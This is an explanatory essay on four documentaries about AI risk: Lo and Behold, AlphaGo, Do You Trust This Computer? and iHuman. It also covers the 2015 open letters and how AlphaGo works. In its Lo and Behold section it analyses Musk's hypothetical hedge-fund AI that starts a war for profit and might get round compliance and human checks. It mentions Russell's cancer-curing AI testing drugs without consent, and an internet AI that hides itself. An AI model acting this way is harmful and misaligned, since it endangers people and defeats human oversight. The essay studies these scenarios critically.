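# Documentary films about AI risk, 2016–2019: Lo and Behold, AlphaGo, Do You Trust This Computer? and iHuman

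## What are the four films, and what debate about AI did they enter?

Between 2016 and 2019, four feature documentaries brought the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to general audiences: Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World* (2016), Greg Kohs's *AlphaGo* (2017), Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) and Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019). Some of the scientists and entrepreneurs in that debate feared that machines would outthink people and slip out of their control. Some, often the same people, worried about what AI was already doing to jobs, news, policing and war. Only *Do You Trust This Computer?* and *iHuman* deal with AI risk throughout. *Lo and Behold* is about the internet and covers AI in part, and *AlphaGo* follows a board game contest.

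### The films

Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold*, a 98-minute documentary about the internet, premiered on 23 January 2016 at the Sundance Film Festival in Utah. Herzog had been making documentaries for four decades, in places including the Amazon, the Sahara and the South Pole, according to a cinema's programme note, IFC Center's *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World*. The festival's programmer, Vaughn (2016), described the film in *Lo and Behold Reveries of the Connected World* as an examination of people's online lives, with interviewees ranging from internet pioneers to victims of harassment. The film covers AI through self-driving cars and robots. Herzog filmed a four-limbed robot and a team of football-playing robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Rea and Spice reported in *CMU Scientists Star in Werner Herzog's Latest Film* (2016). An early review, Green Bank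 Observatory's *Werner Herzog’s internet doc Lo and Behold is a must-see* (2016), says the robots appear only briefly.

Kohs learned his trade at NFL Films, the American football league's production company, and won ten Emmy Awards there. The 90-minute *AlphaGo* is about the match between the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol and a program from DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. Go is an ancient Chinese board game with simple rules and far more possible positions than chess. In a piece for the Tribeca Film Festival in New York, also titled *AlphaGo*, Hollander promised a film as much about the human mind as about the future of AI. After the premiere there on 21 April 2017, the American Go Association (2017) reported that "the people were the stars".

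Paine had made *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) and a sequel. He said in The Film Collaborative's *Press Kit Do You Trust This Computer* (2018) that the idea for his AI film came when he plugged his phone into his laptop, saw the question "Do you trust this computer?" and realised his answer was no. The film premiered in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and one of its interviewees, invited his Twitter followers to watch it free that weekend, as Fortune (2018) reported. It runs 79 minutes, according to ROCO Films' *Do You Trust This Computer?*, and moves from medical diagnosis and driverless cars to unemployment, weapons, election campaigns and machines beyond human control.

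Hessen Schei, a Norwegian director, was best known for *Drone* (2014), about the CIA's secret drone war. *iHuman* premiered in Amsterdam at IDFA, the world's largest documentary festival, which ran from 20 November to 1 December 2019. The British Council's *iHuman* describes the film as a political thriller about AI, power and social control, and raises the question of whether anyone can regulate the industry. Most listings give a running time of 99 minutes, but the sales agent's page, Cinephil's *iHUMAN*, gives 95. Some of the film's speakers suggest that a self-sufficient AI would leave the human species as "major collateral damage", in the words of Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* (2019).

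### The ideas behind the warnings

Most of the AI shown in these films uses *deep learning*, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a web of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Programmers told older AI systems exactly what to do, whereas deep learning researchers design a structure that can turn into many different algorithms depending on the data they feed it, as OpenAI (2015) explained when it announced its founding.

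Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, tells a charming story about deep learning in *Do You Trust This Computer?*. The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018), a distributor's transcript of the film's speech and captions, records his account. Ng's team let a network with no prior knowledge watch YouTube for a week on about a thousand computers. When the team looked inside afterwards, they found one unit that responded to human faces and, to their surprise, another that responded to cats. The story also shows why deep learning worries people, because nobody wrote the cat detector and the team could only learn that it existed by looking inside the network. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, says later in the film that even the people who create AI do not fully understand it.

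*Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, including physics, programming and negotiation. AlphaGo, which could beat a champion at Go but do nothing else, was not a superintelligence. People in the films use the word loosely, so two speakers can agree that superintelligence is coming and still expect very different things. Musk describes an AI smarter than any human and eventually smarter than all humans combined, while James Barrat, a writer on AI, applies the word to "anything smarter than us".

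The usual argument is that such a machine could do harm without malice if it had a *misspecified objective*, a goal that leaves out things its makers care about. An AI that pursues such a goal well does damage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer, whose method conflicts with much else that people value. It might, say, test drugs on patients without their consent because nobody had included consent in the goal. Musk compares humanity to an anthill in the path of a road, which the builders destroy even though they have nothing against ants.

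A misspecified objective can do harm long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Kosinski's example is the AI behind Facebook's news feed, which was designed to keep users engaged. It succeeded, and false stories spread because they engaged people, although Kosinski adds that Facebook's own engineers disliked those stories.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, though people could survive the latter. Musk's example of such a loss is an AI that serves as "an immortal dictator", whereas a human dictator would eventually die. In the flash crash of 2010, which Paine also covers, trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of stock-market value vanished within minutes. The market recovered, so the crash doesn't meet this definition. Paine uses "existential" more loosely. In his *Director's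 Statement* for Do You Trust This Computer?, he names the "existential threat" of autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision each time, as the film's biggest concern. Russell argues on camera that such weapons would kill people in large numbers, a terrible outcome but one well short of extinction.

*Present harms* are damage from AI already in use or close to it, such as surveillance, job loss, manipulation and biased decisions. IDFA's festival note for Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019) mentions algorithms in law enforcement that strengthen existing biases. If past records show more arrests in one district because more officers patrolled it, software trained on those records will send officers there again.

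### The debate from 2009 to 2018

Fear of uncontrollable machines had reached documentary film before Herzog. Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man*, which premiered in New York in April 2009, is a portrait of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to Tribeca Film Festival's *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil believed that humans and machines would fuse within about 30 years and become superintelligent beings who might live forever. He also predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, according to IDFA's *Transcendent Man* (2009). Ptolemy included critics who warned that people might not be able to control such machines, according to the synopsis in Apple TV's *Transcendent Man*. But the film relies on one man's extrapolation from exponential growth, so viewers could accept or dismiss the forecast depending on whether they trusted him. In Paine's 2018 film, Kurzweil was one of more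 than twenty people who spoke. Others were working researchers who could point to results, and some of the most worried were leaders of the field.

Much of that shift happened within about eighteen months. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than its makers could be impossible to correct once it was running, so they would have to get its goals right beforehand. His best-known example is an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Late that year the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark Silicon Republic recalled when he died.

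From 2 to 4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, gathered researchers and entrepreneurs in Puerto Rico, and an open letter followed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dated 11 January, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign, including Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and all three founders of DeepMind. On 15 January, Musk gave $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

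The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is milder than its reputation. It starts with progress in tasks such as speech recognition and image classification, then argues that because everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, magnifying that intelligence could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. It therefore says researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as capable: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter mentions "pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction, and it calls for research in law, economics and computer science, not a ban or pause. This mildness probably helps to explain why it was signed by both Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic about existential risk, and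 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. At least one signatory appears in each of the four films: Musk in Herzog's, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis in Kohs's, Russell and several others in Paine's, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever in Hessen Schei's.

A second letter, on 28 July 2015, did ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. GBH (2015) reported that the idea was Russell's, and the Future of Life Institute announced the letter at an international AI conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons to include armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades". They granted that replacing soldiers with machines could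 reduce casualties for the owner's side, but argued that it would also make going to war easier.

The signatories mainly argued that autonomous weapons would proliferate because, unlike nuclear weapons, they don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain. Once a major power began to develop them, others would follow, factories would produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would get them on the black market. This argument doesn't depend on machines disobeying people. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", and cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had supported. An early copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) shows a total of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

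Viewers of *Do You Trust This Computer?* could easily mistake the two letters for one. Paine puts the date of the weapons letter on screen and plays news reports about a ban on killer robots. Then Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes the January letter, saying that "this open letter" would redefine the goal of AI research as beneficial intelligence. The edit makes a call for more research seem as urgent as a call for a ban, and makes the field look more united behind a ban than it was.

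OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit laboratory with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that AI might one day match human performance on virtually every intellectual task, and that the damage it could do was as hard to imagine as the benefit. They wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release, in which they also said they wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's own site now lacks the word "safely". Musk returns to the idea of sharing AI in Paine's film, where he says the least frightening future he can think of is one with "democratized AI".

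Until then the debate had rested mostly on forecasts. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one between 9 and 15 March 2016. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that this milestone came a decade earlier than many had predicted. People who thought AI was moving faster than expected could now cite a public event, as Paine's interviewees do.

Two years later, a data scandal drew public attention to present harms. On 17 March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had acquired the personal data of millions of Facebook users to target voters. Al Jazeera's *Cambridge Analytica and Facebook* (2018) explains that about 270,000 people agreed to share their data through an app, which also collected data from their friends, bringing the total above 50 million. Paine's film opened less than three weeks after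 the story broke, with a long passage on Cambridge Analytica and a closing card in memory of Hawking, who had died on 14 March.

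## How does Lo and Behold fit AI into a film about the internet?

*Lo and Behold* devotes one of its ten chapters to AI and includes some earlier scenes of self-driving cars and robots. Most of the film is about computer networks, the people who built them and what would happen if they failed. Network failure was also the subject the film's sponsor had in mind.

### A film that began as advertising

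NetScout, a company in Massachusetts, makes hardware and software that other companies use to monitor their networks and protect them from attack. In 2015 few people outside its industry had heard of it, and its advertising agency, Pereira & O'Dell, suggested commissioning short films from Herzog. According to Co.Create's *Does The Internet Dream About Itself?*, NetScout wanted the films to be about what would happen if something disrupted the internet.

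Herzog took NetScout's proposal for a commercial and declined. Jim McNiel, NetScout's marketing chief, told the story in an *Adweek* article, which Mitnick Security, the company of one of the film's interviewees, later reposted as *An Unexpected Journey With Werner Herzog*. McNiel reminded Herzog of his public-service films for AT&T about texting while driving, but Herzog replied that the internet didn't interest him enough. When a severed cable cut off large parts of Arizona, McNiel sent him a news report about it. Herzog said he had got by fine in the 1980s. McNiel answered that without the internet people would go back to the 1880s, and Herzog gave in.

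Accounts differ on how the shorts became a feature. McNiel quotes a note in which Herzog, after filming at a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, told him that the project had become much bigger than anyone expected. Motherboard reports that a visit to the computing pioneer Ted Nelson on his houseboat changed Herzog's mind.

They also differ on how much control NetScout had. Herzog told Co.Create that the company left him completely alone. Motherboard reports that he had final cut and that NetScout asked for only one change, the removal of some of the most abhorrent comments by internet trolls. But McNiel told Redding and Hunt, in *The Two Werner Herzogs*, that he had devised the ten chapters and the list of interviewees himself, although Herzog suggested names too, and that he had to rein Herzog in when the film got too dark. Both men had a reason to exaggerate, since Herzog's reputation depends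 on his independence and McNiel's on the success of his campaign. The accounts may be partly compatible, because a sponsor could choose the subjects and still leave the director alone during filming. But McNiel's claim that he reined Herzog in is hard to reconcile with Herzog's claim that he was left alone.

The agency stated its purpose openly when it entered the film for advertising prizes. In its entry for Cannes Lions (2018), it called the film "An ad that viewers paid to watch" and said it would illustrate people's absolute dependence on constant connectivity and introduce the heroes who protect it. In an earlier entry, for Cannes Lions (2017), the agency explained how the film would help sales. If internet security became a mainstream theme, friends and colleagues would ask the people who buy security products about the film, and NetScout's sales force could then follow up. NetScout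 calls the people it supplies "Guardians of the Connected World".

So the sponsor's business does show in two of the ten chapters, one on the collapse of the internet and one on hackers, which make roughly the case that NetScout would make to sell its products. The film's gaps may matter as much. *Werner Herzog takes on the Internet* (Ivers, 2016) quotes the *New York Times* critic A. O. Scott, who thought that the film neglected connectivity "as a tool of corporate and state power". That omission suited NetScout, which helped to develop technology for logging the data that crosses a network, though neither McNiel nor Herzog describes the company asking for it. The AI chapter owes less to the sponsor, since Musk's warning about AI did nothing to sell network monitoring, though his fame helped the campaign.

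### Where AI comes in

The ten chapters run as follows:

1. *The Early Days*: Leonard Kleinrock shows Herzog the room at UCLA from which researchers sent the first message between two distant computers in 1969. They were typing "login" and the system crashed after "lo", which gave Herzog his title.
2. *The Glory of the Net*: Amateurs help medical research by playing an online game about folding molecules, and the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun describes an online course in which 412 students did better than the best student at Stanford. Self-driving cars and robot footballers follow.
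3. *The Dark Side*: The Catsouras family tell how strangers tormented them with photographs of their daughter's body after a car crash.
4. *Life Without the Net*: Herzog visits people in Green Bank, West Virginia, who believe that wireless signals make them ill, and a clinic for internet addicts near Seattle.
5. *The End of the Net*: Astronomers and others discuss what a large solar flare would do.
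6. *Earthly Invaders*: Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who went to prison, and a security analyst talk about break-ins and cyberwar.
7. *Internet on Mars*: Musk explains his plan for a colony, and Herzog volunteers to go.
8. *Artificial Intelligence*: Roboticists and Musk talk about what machines can do and might do.
9. *The Internet of Me*: Interviewees imagine surroundings that adapt to each person's wishes.
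10. *The Future*: Brain researchers expect people to "tweet" their thoughts one day.

AI therefore first appears among the glories of the internet. Thrun points out that after a road accident only the driver learns from the mistake, whereas a self-driving car can pass the lesson to every other car at once, so that none of them repeats it. This advantage over human learning would apply to many jobs besides driving, but a fault in shared software would reach every car just as quickly as an improvement.

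The robot footballers are cylinders on wheels, which Jonathan Romney described in Film Comment as "like little self-propelled dustbins". Researchers in the field aim to build a team that can beat the human world champions by 2050. Herzog asks one of the researchers, Joydeep Biswas, whether he loves Robot 8, the team's best player, and Biswas says that he and his colleagues do.

After the Mars interviews, Herzog cites a saying that war sometimes dreams of itself, which he credits to the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. He asks several interviewees whether the internet might do the same. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gives the clearest answer. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web and chose not to patent it, and other people built websites on it. In that sense, Zittrain says, the web is the internet dreaming of itself. He uses "dream" to mean something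 that grows on the network without anyone planning it. The New Republic's *Werner Herzog dreams electric sheep* instead interprets Herzog's question as asking whether the internet could be conscious.

Herzog didn't expect an answer. In UCLA Samueli's *Werner Herzog film follows internet from its birth at UCLA* (2016), he said that nobody can properly define dreams or consciousness, with or without computers. That may be true, but his question draws attention to consciousness just before the film turns to the risks of AI, and a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. A viewer who concludes that AI is safe until it becomes conscious would have misunderstood the argument Musk makes a few minutes later.

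The AI chapter begins with robots built for disasters, including Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which hangs in mid-air and tests its limbs. One roboticist lowers expectations by saying that it will be great when robots have "anything resembling the intelligence of a cockroach". The comparison is fair for machines that have to move through the world, because a cockroach finds food and escapes danger without help, and no robot in 2016 could look after itself so well. But it is a poor measure of AI that works only with information, such as AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go within two months of the film's premiere.

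Another scientist speculates that if an AI arose on the internet, it wouldn't necessarily reveal itself. A five-star review of *Lo and Behold* called this the most arresting moment in the film. It is also the weakest reasoning in the chapter, since nobody explains how such an AI could arise, and a viewer can't test the idea because finding no sign of an AI is what we would expect if it were hiding. According to Video Highlight's *Lo and behold Reveries of the connected world 2016*, a summary of the film's transcript, Musk speaks next. He begins by rejecting the idea of an AI with its own plans, so in this order his argument works as a correction.

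### Musk's hedge fund

Musk thinks the biggest risk is an AI that does what its owners have set it to do. *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016) transcribes the passage, in which he says the AI "will follow the will of people that establish its utility function", and that if they haven't thought it out well, the result could be bad even when their intent is benign. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and the AI chooses the action it expects to score highest.

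Musk then imagines a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of the fund's portfolio. The AI does better by causing an event that moves prices than by trying to predict one, as an ordinary trader would. It shorts consumer stocks (sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), buys defence stocks, and then starts a war. Consumer companies lose value and arms makers gain, so both bets pay off. Musk says this "would obviously be quite bad."

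If V is the value of the portfolio, the AI picks the action *a* with the highest expected value, E[V | *a*]. The fund's owners presumably care about other people at least a little, so they would want the highest E[V − *c*H | *a*], where H is the harm done to others and *c* is the weight they give to it. Because they never mentioned harm, the AI behaves as if *c* were zero. If honest trading would earn $1 billion and the war $5 billion, the AI picks the war however many people it would kill, unless their deaths also lower the portfolio's value. Hurting people isn't its goal, and it hasn't misunderstood its instructions. This is a clear case of a misspecified objective, and Musk explains it in only a few sentences.

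However, the example assumes a very capable AI. A program given only share prices would have no information about wars, let alone about how they benefit arms makers. Musk's AI needs a broad understanding of politics and business. It also needs some way to start a war, perhaps by forging intelligence or breaking into military computers, but Musk doesn't specify one. Both requirements put it far beyond the trading software of 2016.

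The AI must also be free to act. In Musk's story, no compliance officer asks why the fund is betting so heavily on arms, no regulator or broker stops the trades, and nobody at the fund reads the plan or switches the machine off. A real hedge fund could limit its AI to placing orders and have a person approve the large ones. These checks would help, but they would also make the AI slower and less profitable, and a fund would be tempted to drop them if its competitors had. An AI as capable as Musk imagines might also find ways around them. The example therefore shows that a bad utility function becomes more dangerous as the AI gains abilities and people supervise it less, not that it leads to disaster by itself.

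The choice of a hedge fund is also odd. Musk has just said that even a benign intent could end badly, but making a rich fund richer isn't an especially benign goal. An AI told to cure cancer, Stuart Russell's example in Paine's film, fits his point better. The hedge fund example suggests instead that the problem is greedy people. Motherboard draws a similar conclusion, that people have more to fear from themselves than from clever machines or the network. Musk would probably agree in part, since people write the utility function. But kinder fund managers wouldn't solve his problem if they also forgot to mention something important.

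Herzog follows the warning with a joke. He cuts to a shadowy room with a statue of a Cylon, one of the murderous machines in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, and remarks that a war of the kind Musk describes would be "much more prosaic" than an invasion by the aliens standing in SpaceX's lobby. Taken literally, the line supports Musk, because it implies that the danger would be duller than an army of robots. But the image undercuts his point. Musk has just spent a minute explaining that the AI needs no will of its own, and Herzog then shows a familiar image of machines that have one. In the series' 2004 remake, the Cylons aren't even aliens, since humans build them and they rebel. The joke also invites the audience to laugh at Musk for fearing AI while keeping a killer robot in his lobby, and viewers may well remember the statue better than his example of the portfolio.

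### Solar flares and AI

Herzog covers the threat from the sun more thoroughly. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz describes the Carrington Event of 1859, a solar storm that wrecked telegraph equipment. The Creators Project quotes her saying that even much smaller flares disrupt communications and cause power cuts today. Other interviewees say that damage to the networks would disrupt the food supply, which relies on computers to send goods where people need them. The cosmologist Lawrence Krauss concludes that "modern civilization would collapse".

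A viewer can check much of this. The storm of 1859 happened, physicists understand how such storms disturb power lines and satellites, and astronomers can estimate from other stars how often large flares occur. The last step, from long power cuts to social collapse, is much less certain. How well a society copes with months without power depends on engineering, stockpiles and government, which are outside Krauss's field of cosmology. Computer Weekly goes further than Krauss, calling a repeat of the Carrington Event potentially "an extinction-level event" for all but a few of the most primitive societies. Yet people in 1859 lived through the storm without difficulty because they depended so little on electricity. A collapse from which people recovered would be a catastrophe but wouldn't meet the usual definition of an existential risk.

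The film gives AI no comparable treatment. AI has no equivalent of the Carrington Event, so Herzog could hardly have offered a frequency or a record of damage. But he could have asked Musk how the AI would start its war, or asked one of the roboticists whether the story was plausible. Romney criticizes the same failure to follow up elsewhere in the film. When Herzog asks a security analyst whether we might be in a cyberwar without noticing it, the analyst says "Sure" and Herzog moves on.

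Solar flares and AI also call for different responses. Nobody can prevent a solar flare, so it is sensible to strengthen power grids and keep reserves, but people decide whether to build an AI, what goal to give it and how closely to watch it. Herzog presents both threats mainly as signs of how fragile modern life has become, which suits flares much better than AI.

### What critics made of it

As of June 2026, Rotten Tomatoes counted 92% of 143 critics' reviews of the film as positive. The critics' average rating was more moderate, at 7.5 out of 10 according to Apple TV. Ordinary viewers liked the film less, with 68% positive.

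Critics who enjoyed the film mostly enjoyed Herzog himself. In *The Future More Vivid*, Gray thought it one of Herzog's best documentaries in recent years and liked its "happy-to-be-dark jokiness". Gray wrote that Herzog knows he is a showman playing to a crowd when he films Buddhist monks looking at their phones and asks whether they have stopped meditating. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Lo and Behold' director Werner Herzog shows he is a fanatical dreamer* gave the film a B+ but described the dreaming computers as bringing it close to self-parody. Romney, who disliked the film, thought it had too many ideas and left too little time to think about any of them.

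Critics disagreed about whether Herzog was for or against the technology. TheWrap's review called *Lo and Behold* "more starry-eyed than cynical" and described it as a Herzogian gloss on a corporate promotional video. Computer Weekly's review described it as one-sided in its scepticism. Atkinson, in *Werner Herzog Wants To Know*, called his position "clearly Ludditic". Herzog's deadpan allows all of these readings, which makes it a poor way to deliver a warning, because viewers can't tell how worried he wants them to be.

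Few critics engaged with the AI chapter as an argument. Atkinson thought the idea of an intelligence emerging from the internet deserved scrutiny, and that Herzog might get further with "a few A.I. classes under his belt". According to The Long and Short's review, the film raised good questions about AI but answered none satisfactorily. In Vice's *In new film Werner Herzog tackles something even scarier than nature*, Adam Nayman observed that the film seemed to stoke fears of tools escaping human control, which he found an intriguing twist on Herzog's old theme of nature's indifference.

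Reviews conveyed Musk's argument least well. Film Comment, The New Republic and The Christian Science Monitor all discuss his interview, but they write about Mars and leave out the hedge fund. The Arts Desk's *DVD/Blu-ray* mentions the war but says Musk warned that "self-aware computers" might start it, which is almost exactly the idea he set out to reject.

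## What does AlphaGo show, and is it a warning?

Nobody in *AlphaGo* explains how a machine might come to do harm, as Musk does with his hedge fund example. For most of the film, the only question is whether a program can beat a man at a board game. Many viewers still came away sad, and some uneasy. Kohs gets this effect mainly by filming faces, especially Lee Sedol's. He also recorded things about the program that would support a warning, but he uses them for suspense.

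### How a computer learned to play Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins.

Older game programs relied on search, trying each legal move, then each reply to it, and so on. A player has about 20 possible moves in a chess position and about 200 in a Go position, according to the film's narration, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*. Looking four moves ahead means checking 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences in chess but 200⁴ = 1.6 billion in Go, and the gap widens with every further move. Programs also had trouble telling who was ahead in Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate, but Go stones are all alike, and a group that looks safe may turn out to be doomed many moves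 later. Go masters judge positions by intuition, and when asked why they played a move, they may say only that it felt right.

DeepMind replaced the intuition with two neural networks. The *policy network* estimates how likely a strong human would be to play each move in a given position. DeepMind trained it on games that strong amateurs had played online, 100,000 of them according to the film and 160,000 according to MIT Technology Review. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A *tree search* then uses both networks to explore continuations, typically 50 or 60 moves deep. AlphaGo also played millions of games against versions of itself and learned from the results.

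DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* gives the rule that guides the search. Slightly simplified, the program keeps exploring whichever move *a* has the highest

Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) / (1 + N(*a*)),

where Q is how well the move has turned out in the continuations tried so far, P is the policy network's probability that a human would play it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* sets how much weight human habits get. At the start N is zero, so the program looks first at moves a human would consider. As N grows, the second term shrinks and Q decides. A move that hardly any human would play can therefore still win if the first few tries go well.

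AlphaGo tries to choose the move most likely to win, regardless of the margin. It prefers a move that wins by half a point 95% of the time to one that wins by twenty points 90% of the time. Commentators in the film take such "slack" moves for laziness or error, until one speaker points out that human players had been using the score as an imperfect stand-in for the chance of winning. DeepMind could give its program the right objective because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Nobody has defined success as exactly for running a hospital or a hedge fund, which is the main reason to be careful about drawing hopeful or gloomy lessons from AlphaGo for the rest of life.

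### Fan Hui finds a weakness

In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European Go champion, to its London office. Fan, who was born in China and moved to France at 18, half expected scientists to wire him up and scan his brain, but they wanted him to play against AlphaGo. He was confident because his opponent was "just a program", but he lost all five games. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before. "I don't understand myself anymore," he says in the film, before going out alone for an hour's walk. When the result became public, his wife told him to stay off the internet, where other players were writing that he wasn't a real professional.

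The insult had some basis. Fan was a 2-dan, while Lee was a 9-dan, the highest rank, and had won 18 world titles. Lee had studied Fan's games and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He reasoned that AlphaGo could not catch up with him in a few months, and no human player could have. His mistake was to judge a learning program by the last level he had seen it reach. This is the film's most useful lesson for AI forecasters, and Kohs doesn't comment on it.

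Fan came back to DeepMind as an adviser, played AlphaGo from morning to night and found a serious weakness. One of the team says the program understood most positions extremely well but had "tricky lumps of knowledge" it understood very poorly. In those it could become "completely delusional" and treat dead stones as living ones. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. In a test match shortly before they left for Seoul, AlphaGo won one game and lost another in a way that, they say, would have made them look extremely foolish in public. They ran out of time, stopped changing the code and went anyway. *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, Crosbie's report from the premiere, rightly presents this as the source of the film's tension.

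The film is also a fair picture of how a company behaves when it has a deadline and knows of a fault it can't locate. DeepMind risked only embarrassment and a million-dollar prize. The maker of a driverless car or an autonomous weapon could face the same pressure with lives at stake, and its product might be just as impressive in every ordinary test.

### Five games in Seoul

Lee arrived as a national celebrity in a country where about eight million people play Go. Early in game one, which he eventually resigned, he glances at the face of the man opposite, as he would with any opponent. But Aja Huang is only the DeepMind programmer who places AlphaGo's stones, and his face reveals nothing. Fan, who had played AlphaGo himself, says you begin to doubt your own moves because you can't sense fear or confidence in it as you can in a person.

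In game two, Lee was smoking on a terrace when AlphaGo played move 37, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally avoid playing one so far from the edge because it gives the opponent too much territory along the side. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee came back and took more than twelve minutes to reply. The stone later connected with others across the board, and AlphaGo won.

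A DeepMind researcher later checked the program and found that its policy network had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. This number is P in the rule above, a prediction of human play, though people often quote it as a measure of the move's brilliance. The search chose the move despite the low estimate. Hassabis argues in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that anyone can be original in Go by playing at random, so a creative move must also work. Move 37 met that standard, and Lee says in the film that it changed his mind about whether a machine could be creative.

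Lee attacked from the beginning of game three, which wasn't his style, and lost again. That settled the match, though the players had agreed to finish all five games.

Game four is the film's climax. AlphaGo was ahead when Lee, short of time, played move 78, wedging a white stone between black ones in the centre. The policy network had rated the chance of a human playing it at 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, which the team rounds to 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gives for move 37. The search spends little time on moves the network rates as so unlikely, and AlphaGo seems to have been unprepared for this one. Its estimate of its chances fell sharply, and it began to play moves that made the commentators laugh. The weakness that Fan had found was probably at least partly to blame. AlphaGo resigned, and people ran out into the streets to celebrate. Lee said move 78 was the only move he could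 see. At the premiere, Kohs told the audience that this game was when he "knew I really had a film".

In game five AlphaGo again played moves that looked like blunders. The DeepMind team spent the whole game worrying that it had misjudged the board and would lose embarrassingly, but AlphaGo won. One researcher then admits that none of them knew Go well enough to judge what their program was doing.

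This admission matters more for AI risk than anything the film's speakers say about risk directly. In game four the strange moves were real errors, while in game five the program was winning even though its makers feared it was losing. They couldn't tell the two cases apart from the moves, and often the professional commentators couldn't either. In Go that hardly matters, because the result is clear once the game ends. A company that takes strategic advice from a program whose reasoning it can't follow may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and may have acted on much more of it by then. Another speaker in the film looks forward to such trust, saying that machines will "gain our confidence" because they will often guess better than people.

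### Unease without an argument

Before the match, Lee smiles slightly and says, "I'm going to do my best to protect humans." Fan remarks that Lee used to play for his country and himself but was now playing for humanity. This gives the audience a side to support, and Kohs shows Lee losing in close-up, twitching, gasping, slapping the side of his head and tapping his fingers while he thinks. After the third defeat, Lee apologises to the public for not playing better.

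The winners aren't happy either. A member of DeepMind's team, whom MIT Technology Review takes to be Hassabis, couldn't celebrate after seeing Lee try so hard and end up so disappointed. Another speaker recalls a "heavy sadness" on the floor of the hotel where game two took place. During game four, one researcher felt his stomach sink as AlphaGo went wrong, but he was also relieved for Lee.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, took this mood seriously in Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory* (2019). She had felt little when she read about the match, but the film astonished her. She wrote that the result didn't seem like a victory for humanity in the way that conquering a disease or the first moon landing did. The sadness might be sympathy for Lee or nostalgia that people ought to get over, she said, but it might also be "a kind of warning" that technology is only ever a means, valuable insofar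 as it improves people's lives, which AlphaGo had yet to show it could do. A reader objected in a comment that technology can also be valuable for the knowledge it brings, and that the methods behind AlphaGo were more likely than most to improve people's lives.

Sympathy probably explains more of the sadness than Véliz allows. AlphaGo had a likeable human opponent who apologised for losing, and a vaccine has none. Viewers feel much the same when a great boxer loses his title to another human, and they don't conclude that boxing threatens humanity. Her question about purpose is still a good one, and it doesn't depend on how anyone felt about the match in Seoul. DeepMind's answer was that Go was a test. According to the American Go Association, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told the premiere audience that AI could "win at other things" and solve other problems.

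### What Bostrom and Rees add

The cast list on Flick Movies includes Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both had warned about extreme risks from technology for years. Kohs gives them very little time, though a viewer who knew their work might expect them to supply the missing argument.

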